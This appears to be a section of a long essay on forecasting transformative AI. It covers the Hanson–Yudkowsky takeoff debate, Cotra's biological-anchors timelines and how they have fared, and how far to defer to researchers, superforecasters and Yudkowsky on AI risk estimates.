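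Part of Hanson's reason was that the inventors of farming and industry had gained only a limited lead. Edinburgh was among the first places to industrialise, but it needed trade with the rest of Europe, and others could copy what it did. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking new land, and the rest from neighbours copying or intermarrying with them.

His other reason was that most progress comes from thousands of small improvements by many builders and users. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If any small group could get far ahead by improving its own tools, this one seemed well placed to do it, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

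Hanson expected AI to improve in the same gradual way, mainly by accumulating knowledge, which he called content. In his view, a lone project could get far ahead of the others only if a few insights into a mind's basic design, or architecture, mattered much more than content. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would make it about a million times as powerful, but he thought even that would be nowhere near enough for one machine to overtake the world.

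### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought the right method depends on the problem. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they understood each part precisely. For predicting how long a textbook or student essay will take, past cases are a better guide than a detailed plan. But when something has new causes, people who consult the past end up arguing about which cases are similar, which Yudkowsky later called "reference class tennis". He thought the best anyone can do then is take what he called the weak inside view, which means reasoning about the causes and drawing rough conclusions where the arguments strongly favour one side.

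Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to Moore's law, the steady growth in the computing power of chips. Human engineers produce that trend, and their brains have always run at the same speed. If minds that ran a million times faster took over the work, he would expect progress to speed up, however long the old trend had lasted, though he couldn't say by how much. He considered farming and industry poor guides for the same reason. They changed what people could do but not the human brain, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would be improving the thing that makes the improvements.

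In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky described his scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team would combine published research with some deep insights of its own to build an AI that could reprogram itself. He guessed that this would take about ten more big insights. He also expected a well-designed mind to need less data and fewer computing operations than a human does. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as writing that the rise would take weeks or hours. Elsewhere in the debate, he said his core argument would still hold if it took two years.

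His main evidence was that natural selection had produced human brains from those of our ancestors without seeming to need exponentially more time for each further improvement. Human reasoning also has obvious flaws, so he saw no sign that better design would stop helping at the human level. Hanson accepted that there was plenty of room for improvement but said this did not show that anyone could find many powerful improvements quickly.

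Hanson also rejected the claim that self-improving AI was too new for comparison. He argued that everything is new in some respects, and that people understand new things through concepts that have worked on old ones. Thousands of economists had tested the concepts he used, while Yudkowsky had worked out his own and few others had adopted them. This objection is in keeping with epistemic modesty, and it gives a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's confidence. But the historical record Hanson relied on contains only two well-documented changes of era, and the growth rate before the first is a rough estimate. He put the chance that the pattern would break at between a quarter and a half. The two cases may show that growth can accelerate enormously, but they can't establish how far a third acceleration would spread.

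### A date from computing power

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She combined trends in computing with comparisons to biology, which she called biological anchors. The blogger Scott Alexander goes through the calculation in a 2022 post, *Biological Anchors*.

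One of Cotra's anchors is the human brain's computation. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, each passing on a signal about once a second. If each signal counts as one arithmetic operation, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though plausible estimates range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Cotra assumed that AI would be ten times less efficient and would need 10¹⁶ operations a second. A neural network performing that much computation would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had about 10¹¹.

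Training a network takes far more computation than running it. The amount needed for training depends partly on how long it takes to find out whether an attempt has succeeded, which is about a second for a slot machine and perhaps ten years for a new company. If it takes a few hours, the pattern from earlier networks implies that training needs about 10³³ operations. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so the training would have cost about ten quadrillion dollars.

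Cotra expected three trends to bring this within reach:

- The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years.
- Better algorithms would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years.
- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years.

If both halvings take two and a half years, each happens eight times by 2040. Together they cut the cost by a factor of about 65,000, to roughly $150 billion. Spending would have grown to about $180 billion by then, so somebody could afford the training.

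Cotra's own median was later, at 2052. She gave some weight to more demanding anchors, including one based on all the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She also allowed for wide errors and limited how far algorithms could improve. She put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2031 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

The result looked robust, since the median moved only to about 2065 when Alexander changed the weights on the anchors and several other assumptions at once.

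### Was the calculation worth anything?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Yudkowsky argued that the whole approach was mistaken. His main precedent was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec expected human-level AI around 2010, when a supercomputer would match that figure. Supercomputers passed it, but human-level AI did not arrive.

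Yudkowsky argued that the resources needed for AI depend on how well its designers understand the problem. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI from the arrival of a 20-watt computer. In a similar parody by Alexander, a Victorian scientist notices that the moon travels through space and that ships keep getting bigger, and concludes that people will reach space once they can build a ship the size of the moon.

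Moravec estimated only the computation needed to run a brain. Cotra also estimated the far larger amount needed to train one, which was an important improvement. But Yudkowsky's objection still applies to her anchors, because a better training method could make them all irrelevant. He expected people to look for such methods if the existing ones would take until the 2050s, and he thought her dates were too late.

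Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, agreed that transformative AI would almost certainly not arrive in the way Cotra's report assumed. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he wrote that her calculation, unlike a climate model, does not try to include every major influence. It leaves out, for example, the difficulty of finding suitable training data. He thought it could still show which forecasts were hard to defend. By 2060 people would probably be able to afford even enormous training runs, and they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He therefore put the chance of transformative AI by then at 50 per cent, and found it hard to understand anyone who went below 25 or above 75. For 2036 he put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and had little sympathy with figures above 50.

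In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky objected that Yudkowsky had made the biological anchors report seem to assume that AI will come from present methods. He also said that people who expect AI soon for unrelated reasons need not change their minds because of the report. This answers much of Yudkowsky's criticism, but it makes the report less useful as a guide to the near future. Knowing when a very expensive method will become affordable gives a reason to expect AI by about that date, but much less reason to rule out an earlier arrival, since someone may find a cheaper method.

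Cotra's calculation is hard to classify as an inside or an outside view. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, argued in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people should stop using the phrase and name the method they mean. People were using it for base rates (how often something happened in a reference class), but also for extrapolated trends, expert opinion and loose analogies. The evidence for the outside view mostly concerns base rates, and Kokotajlo objected to people claiming that it supports the other methods equally.

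Fox's 40 per cent was a base rate. Hanson's argument depends mostly on an analogy between AI and earlier inventions, because he has too few eras to rely on a base rate alone. Cotra extrapolated trends in price and spending that anyone could check a few years later, and used an analogy with the brain to decide how far to extend them. A survey of AI researchers would be an outside view only in Lewis's wider sense. A forecaster who cites all four may not have four independent reasons, because the surveyed researchers may have drawn on the same trends as Cotra.

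### How the timelines have fared

The trends Cotra extrapolated have held up well, with one large exception. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander reports that she came close on the price of computation and companies' willingness to spend, so she was broadly right about the huge data centres that companies have built since. But she expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and their efficiency roughly tripled each year instead.

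Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. It came mostly from a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She lowered that rate of improvement, about 68 per cent a year, because she thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower. Even without her adjustment, the estimate would have been much too low. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest gains.

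Forecasters had expected effective computation, which combines computing power and algorithmic progress, to grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold. At the faster rate, a trillion-fold increase takes about 12 years instead of about 22. When a 2025 review put the newer figures into a successor to Cotra's model, the estimated date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. Her original report had given less than a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would arrive as early as the median forecast at the time Alexander wrote. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had attributed this overconfidence partly to the model's use of a single number for the rate of algorithmic progress, when it should have allowed for a range of rates that could change over time.

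Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were probably too late. The reason he emphasised was that a new paradigm could replace the one she extrapolated, but Alexander points out that none has. Yudkowsky also allowed that existing methods might succeed early, which is closer to what has happened. Cotra's trends were more useful than he thought, although her median date was a poor guide.

Forecasters now have a more direct measure of progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public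 models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Forecasters can use this trend without comparing AI to a brain, but they must still judge which horizon would be enough to transform the economy and whether success on these tasks carries over to messier work.

METR also found signs that AI was speeding up its own development. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative.

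That month the AI Futures Project published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already accelerating one company's research. All the forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, Karnofsky's upper limit of 50 per cent for 2036 was too low, though his lower limit of 10 per cent was sensible. Nobody can score the new forecasts yet, and they depend heavily on whether the recent acceleration continues.

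### How the takeoff debate has fared

Developers have needed enormous amounts of computing power and data, which counts against Yudkowsky's scenario of advanced AI being built in a basement. In December 2008 he criticised people who hoped to buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain, run the best neural networks on it and produce intelligence without understanding how intelligence works. He compared this to hitting the problem with "a really big rock". Companies have since made much of their progress by training larger and larger neural networks, whose workings they only partly understand.

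Hanson had complained that AI researchers spent too much effort on architecture while their systems were "starved for content". The importance of data supports him, as *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* notes. But one project he found promising was Cyc, a database of millions of common-sense facts that people had entered mostly by hand. Modern models instead learn from large bodies of text using fairly general methods. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a mind's ability to learn matters more than a stock of facts. Hanson also expected brain emulations to come first, and so far he has been wrong.

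Several companies have developed highly capable models, and none has far surpassed the rest of the world, as Hanson expected for the years before a takeoff. But this doesn't show what will happen once AI can do nearly all of the research. METR's finding fits Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would help to improve AI. However, a doubling in the rate of progress at a company with vast computing resources is much less extreme than a basement project overtaking the world in weeks.

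Hanson's main prediction is also untested, since the world economy has not begun to double in months. If it does, he will have correctly predicted the acceleration using the outside view, but we will still need to see how the gains are distributed to know whether he was right that no single project would capture them.

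## Whose estimates of AI risk deserve deference?

Past cases leave forecasters very uncertain about AI, so they have reason to ask what better-informed people believe. John Halstead raised AI risk in the comments on Lewis's essay as a counterexample to strong modesty. Effective altruists disagreed with many AI researchers about the danger. Halstead had found many of the researchers' arguments very weak, and the arguments had hardly changed his mind, but under strong modesty he would still have to move towards the researchers' view. He thought he should instead stop counting them as peers on this question. He added that if Lewis accepted this, it was hard to see how modesty differed from immodesty.

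Lewis admitted that it is tricky to weigh different people's expertise on AI. But he did not see moving towards the more sceptical researchers as a problem for his view, even for someone unimpressed by their reasons. He argued that people who side with experts in comparable cases do better than people who side with non-experts.

### Demoting people who disagree

Suppose you put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent and a researcher puts it at 1 per cent. If you each take the other's figure as a sign of incompetence, you will both keep your own, and whoever is wrong will have dismissed someone who could have corrected them. If you treat each new dissenter the same way, you will eventually count only people who agree with you as peers, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

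Halstead later defended demotion with the example of Geoff and Hilda, whom you trust equally on whether sleeping pills work. Everyone accepts that you may exclude known homeopaths from your peers on a medical question. But if Geoff starts making homeopathic arguments about sleeping pills after you have accepted him as a peer, a strict rule against demotion forbids you to trust him less. Halstead saw no reason to treat the two cases differently. He also denied that demoting Geoff is egotistical, since he would do it because Geoff's reasoning is bad, and he agreed that he should not do it if he were wrong about that.

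The crank who dismisses mathematicians would say the same, so whether demoting an expert is reasonable depends on how often you misjudge good arguments. Suppose you start with even odds that an expert has reasoned badly, and then find the expert's argument weak. If you find 80 per cent of bad arguments weak but also 30 per cent of good ones, the chance that the expert reasoned badly rises to 73 per cent. It rises only to 53 per cent if you find 70 per cent of good arguments weak, as the crank does while believing his judgement is as good as in the first case.

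Halstead is therefore right that a bad argument can count against the person who makes it, but how much it should count depends on the critic's own accuracy. People can check a critic's accuracy on medical questions with known answers, but not yet on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

### What AI researchers and superforecasters think

Lewis's rule also requires an expert class. Halstead had treated AI researchers as the experts on when advanced AI will arrive, but he later doubted that they were the right class, because they had shown skill at AI research, which is different from skill at forecasting long-term trends.

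It was also unclear how sceptical the researchers were. Another commenter told Halstead that researchers and effective altruists gave fairly similar probabilities, and that researchers were simply more inclined to ignore anything less than about 10 per cent likely. The commenter cited *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. About one in five of those contacted replied, 352 in all.

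Survey respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median respondent gave 5 per cent to "extremely bad", for which the survey's example was human extinction. Respondents gave a median 10 per cent chance that AI would become vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of reaching the assumed level. Halstead suspected that effective altruists would give a higher figure. Even so, someone who deferred to the typical respondent would have taken the danger seriously.

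Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was still 5 per cent, though the mean was 9 per cent. Some respondents got a different question, which asked how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10 per cent.

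The wording made an even bigger difference to the dates. The researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to justify. It suggests that many respondents did not have a settled forecast to defer to.

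Superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, are the obvious alternative. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other global threats. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in teams, with prizes for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. The institute counted a disaster as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people survived, and as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

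| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 and 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming machines surpass people at every task | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 2.13% |

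The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of discussion changed few minds. The experts were not a neutral sample, since about 42 per cent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. People who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers for a living. But the experts may also know arguments that generalists have had no reason to study.

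For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute then brought together a smaller group, made up of 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, to look for the sources of their disagreement. At the end, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. They disagreed much less about the next thousand years, with medians of 40 and 30 per cent for a broader class of disasters that included major falls in population and very low well-being. Part of the dispute seems to be about how quickly AI will transform the world.

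Strong modesty does not specify how an outsider should combine such figures. The plain average of 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent is about 1.7 per cent. Multiplying the odds, which suits peers with independent evidence, gives about 0.01 per cent, far below either group's figure. Multiplying would be a mistake here because both groups start from the fact that human extinction is rare, and it would count this fact twice. An outsider who trusts one group much more than the other will end up near that group's figure, so the result depends mostly on the weight given to each group.

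### What a record on short-range questions can show

Some of the tournament's questions covered the next few years, so the institute could compare the groups' accuracy. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the AI experts 24.6 per cent. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the experts at 8.6 per cent.

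These misses are a good reason to trust superforecasters less on how fast AI will progress. They are a weaker reason to distrust their forecasts of extinction, which also depend on whether people can control advanced AI and what happens if they can't. Suppose a superforecaster's 0.38 per cent came from a 50 per cent chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by 2100 and a 0.76 per cent chance that it would then kill everyone. Learning that such AI was certain to arrive would raise the total to 0.76 per cent, a quarter of the experts' figure. To close the gap, the superforecaster would also have to think advanced AI more dangerous. An early arrival might be a reason to think so, because it leaves less time to prepare.

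The misses also don't show that the experts were right about extinction. When progress is rapid, someone who expects everything about AI to be dramatic will do well on questions about progress, whether or not they are right about catastrophe. The institute found no relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-run risk.

A longer forecasting record would help. In November 2025 the institute published the first results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists who answer new questions at regular intervals. On average, they gave a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI would outperform any human software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks. They gave a 28 per cent chance of slow progress, in which it would remain a useful assistant.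 Over time, their answers should show which members are accurate about the near future, and an outsider could then give those members more weight on similar questions.

Some of the forecasters with the best recent records are AI systems. Agence France-Presse reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems had taken the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest also open to people. No AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) found a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in spring 2025.

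Under Lewis's argument, an epistemic superior need not be human. On questions that resolve within months, a modest person should now give considerable weight to the best AI systems' forecasts. Ten systems may not deserve ten times the weight of one, though, because systems trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. Their track record, like the superforecasters', also includes no questions about human survival.

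### Deferring to one person

Many people who worry about AI defer more to Yudkowsky than to a group. By 2022 he had begun to say publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. In June that year Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued against this deference in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. He accepted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and had done more than almost anyone to develop the case for it. But he argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had spent a lot of time on the subject. Garfinkel himself put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

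Garfinkel's clearest evidence was two of Yudkowsky's old predictions. In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The team set out to develop a new programming language, Flare, to build it.

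The other examples are more open to dispute. Garfinkel cited the extreme, localised takeoff that Yudkowsky had defended against Hanson in 2008. He also thought the case for AI risk in the early 2010s had important gaps, especially its reliance on a sudden takeoff, yet Yudkowsky recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50 per cent at that time. Another example was coherence arguments, which start from a theorem that agents with consistent preferences act as if they were maximising some quantity. Critics had argued that the theorem implies little or nothing about how future AI will behave. Garfinkel knew of no place where Yudkowsky had publicly taken this mixed record into account.

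Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said a full review would give a better impression of Yudkowsky. After the discussion, he explained that he had read old documents, formed a view of Yudkowsky's record, and then used the cases that came to mind. He conceded that his central thesis was under-supported, because he had done little to weigh the bad predictions against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights. He also thought he might drop the example about coherence arguments, since commenters had suggested a more charitable reading. He still thought the nanotechnology case was telling, because it was another confident prediction that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone, and Yudkowsky had devoted years of work to it.

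A complete count would be hard to make fair, because anyone who wants a particular side to win can choose which mistakes to include and whether to count related ones separately. Lewis met the same difficulty when he later considered whether COVID-19 had vindicated effective altruists and rationalists over public health experts. Many of the experts had been slow to accept that the virus spread through the air, but some effective altruists and rationalists had put copper tape on their buildings to stop it spreading by touch. Lewis said he still agreed with his essay, though he granted that COVID-19 did not look like compelling evidence for his approach.

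### Ideas or probabilities?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that Garfinkel was judging Yudkowsky by the wrong standard. He argued that someone who breaks new ground must make large claims before the evidence is clear, so "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident. But he thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that by this measure Yudkowsky had one of the best records in the world. His evidence was that effective altruists had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade.

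The shift toward Yudkowsky's view is weaker evidence than it looks. Some people shifted because they already deferred to him, so an outsider can learn little from their agreement except that he is influential. Garfinkel noted that Yudkowsky's 2022 announcement that humanity was doomed caused a large reaction even though it contained no substantial new arguments.

Ngo's other, more serious objection is that Yudkowsky tends to publish his independent impressions, whereas other people often report beliefs they have already adjusted towards everyone else's. Anyone who compares the two as forecasts will favour the people who adjust, even though they may have added nothing to the consensus. If others then defer to them, people with new ideas gradually lose all influence. Lewis's distinction between these two kinds of credence would solve this if everyone said which one they were reporting. Yudkowsky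 rarely did so in his old predictions, so a critic can't tell how much he would have lowered them after allowing for other people's views.

Garfinkel answered that the first person to take a theory seriously is not always the best judge of whether it is true, because thinking innovatively and giving reliable probabilities are separate abilities. Pioneers have usually had longer to think, but they may be attached to their theory, and they may have been early only because they were too confident. People who accepted the theory later have at least shown that they can change their minds. Garfinkel added that by 2022 his readers already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance that everyone would soon die was 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

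Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out how much this matters to funders. Work to prevent an engineered pandemic from causing extinction can save humanity's future only if AI does not destroy it anyway. The chance of meeting that condition is 95 per cent if the risk from AI is 5 per cent, but only 1 per cent if the risk is 99 per cent, which makes the work about a ninety-fifth as valuable. A funder could reasonably support the work in the first case and move the money to reducing AI risk in the second.

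Ngo replied that funders should not adopt one of Yudkowsky's numbers and ignore the rest of his views. Yudkowsky also thinks that most existing AI safety research is useless, so a funder who believed everything he says would not simply move the pandemic money there. Ngo himself corrected for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then gave weight to his whole outlook. He argued that the exact correction would seldom change a decision, since a plan worth funding if Yudkowsky is 90 per cent likely to be right is usually still worth funding at 45 per cent. This is plausible for research grants with very uncertain benefits, but it does not answer Garfinkel, because 5 and 99 per cent differ by much more than a factor of two.

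Ngo developed his approach a few weeks later in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022), where he criticises both Garfinkel and Lewis. His example is a student considering applying to MIT. One adviser thinks the student will probably get in but would regret going, while another thinks the student has little chance but would love it there. Suppose the first adviser puts the chance of admission at 90 per cent and the chance of being happy there at 10 per cent, and the second reverses these figures. Averaging gives 50 per cent for each, which implies a 25 per cent chance that the student gets in and is happy there. Each adviser would put that chance at 9 per cent. Both would therefore discourage the student from spending much effort on the application, but averaging their beliefs makes applying look far more attractive.

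Lewis could avoid this error by asking the advisers directly for the chance of both getting in and being happy, then averaging the two answers. Ngo replies that people seldom do this, and that it fails when advisers disagree about what is worth measuring. He would instead ask each adviser for an overall plan and look for a compromise among them. He compares this to a parliament in which each outlook gets votes in proportion to the quality of its past advice, and its votes go to the decisions that matter most under that outlook. A donor torn between Yudkowsky and his critics could give each outlook a share of the budget rather than settle on one probability of doom.

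One critic objected that this treats people's outlooks as even more sealed off than averaging does, and that it would be better to find out where each outlook's reasoning applies. Ngo agreed that understanding the reasoning is better where possible, and said he meant his method for cases where people lack the time or knowledge. He acknowledged that advice is harder to score than predictions, because people follow only some of it and rarely learn how the rest would have turned out. So a donor may have to go back to people's forecasting records to decide how many votes each person should have.
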